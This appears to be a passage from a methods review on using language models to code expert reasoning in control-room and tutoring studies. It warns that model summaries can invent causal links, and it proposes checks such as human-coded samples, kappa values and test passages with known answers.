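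A model may also learn from what experts do instead of what they say. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o examples of how expert maths teachers had replied to pupils' mistakes, and had it write out the teachers' decision steps. They then gave novice tutors either these steps, steps that experts had described in interviews, or other guidance. Each group had roughly 90 people. Novices given GPT-4o's steps came closer to the experts' scores than those given the steps from the interviews.

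An analyst could try the same with control room voice recordings and display logs, to find checks that operators make but can't describe. These records are less complete than a tutor's written replies, because they don't show when an operator glances at a gauge. Months of records from days when the advice was right would also give the model little information about what experts do when the advice is wrong.

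In studies of AI advice, the analyst's tool may resemble the tool under study. An operator might say, "It came up as a leak, and the charging flow was high," and a language model might summarise this as "The operator confirmed the leak by checking the charging flow." The summary reads better, but it links two remarks that the operator did not link, and it treats the charging flow as confirmation even though the adviser used the same reading. If the adviser is also a language model, it may explain leaks in the same way, so the analyst will find that its reasoning agrees with the operator's. That agreement could come from the summary, much as a level reading and a leak message can agree because they share a sensor.

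Johnson warns that analysts may accept an AI's conclusions too readily. The warning draws on evidence from other fields, because none of the reviewed studies reported a serious case. One suggested safeguard is to go back to the expert and ask, "The system inferred you do X, is that correct?" With operators this is a leading question, since someone who accepted a wrong diagnosis from one piece of software may accept a wrong account of their own thinking from another. It would be better to ask an open question about the same moment and withhold the AI's version until the operator has answered.

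Other precautions take little effort. A human analyst should code a sample of passages before seeing the AI's codes, then calculate kappa between the two sets of codes, with separate values for the rare codes. Two runs of the same model will probably agree, but that is even weaker evidence that the coding is correct than agreement between two people. Every finding should cite the exact words in the transcript, so that anyone can spot material the operator never mentioned. The plant also has to decide whether an outside AI service may store the transcripts.

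The analyst can test a coding model as crews should be tested, with cases whose answers are known. A few prepared passages in which an operator relies on the charging flow are enough to start. If the model codes these passages as independent checks, it has repeated the operator's mistake, and the analyst should code that part of the material by hand.
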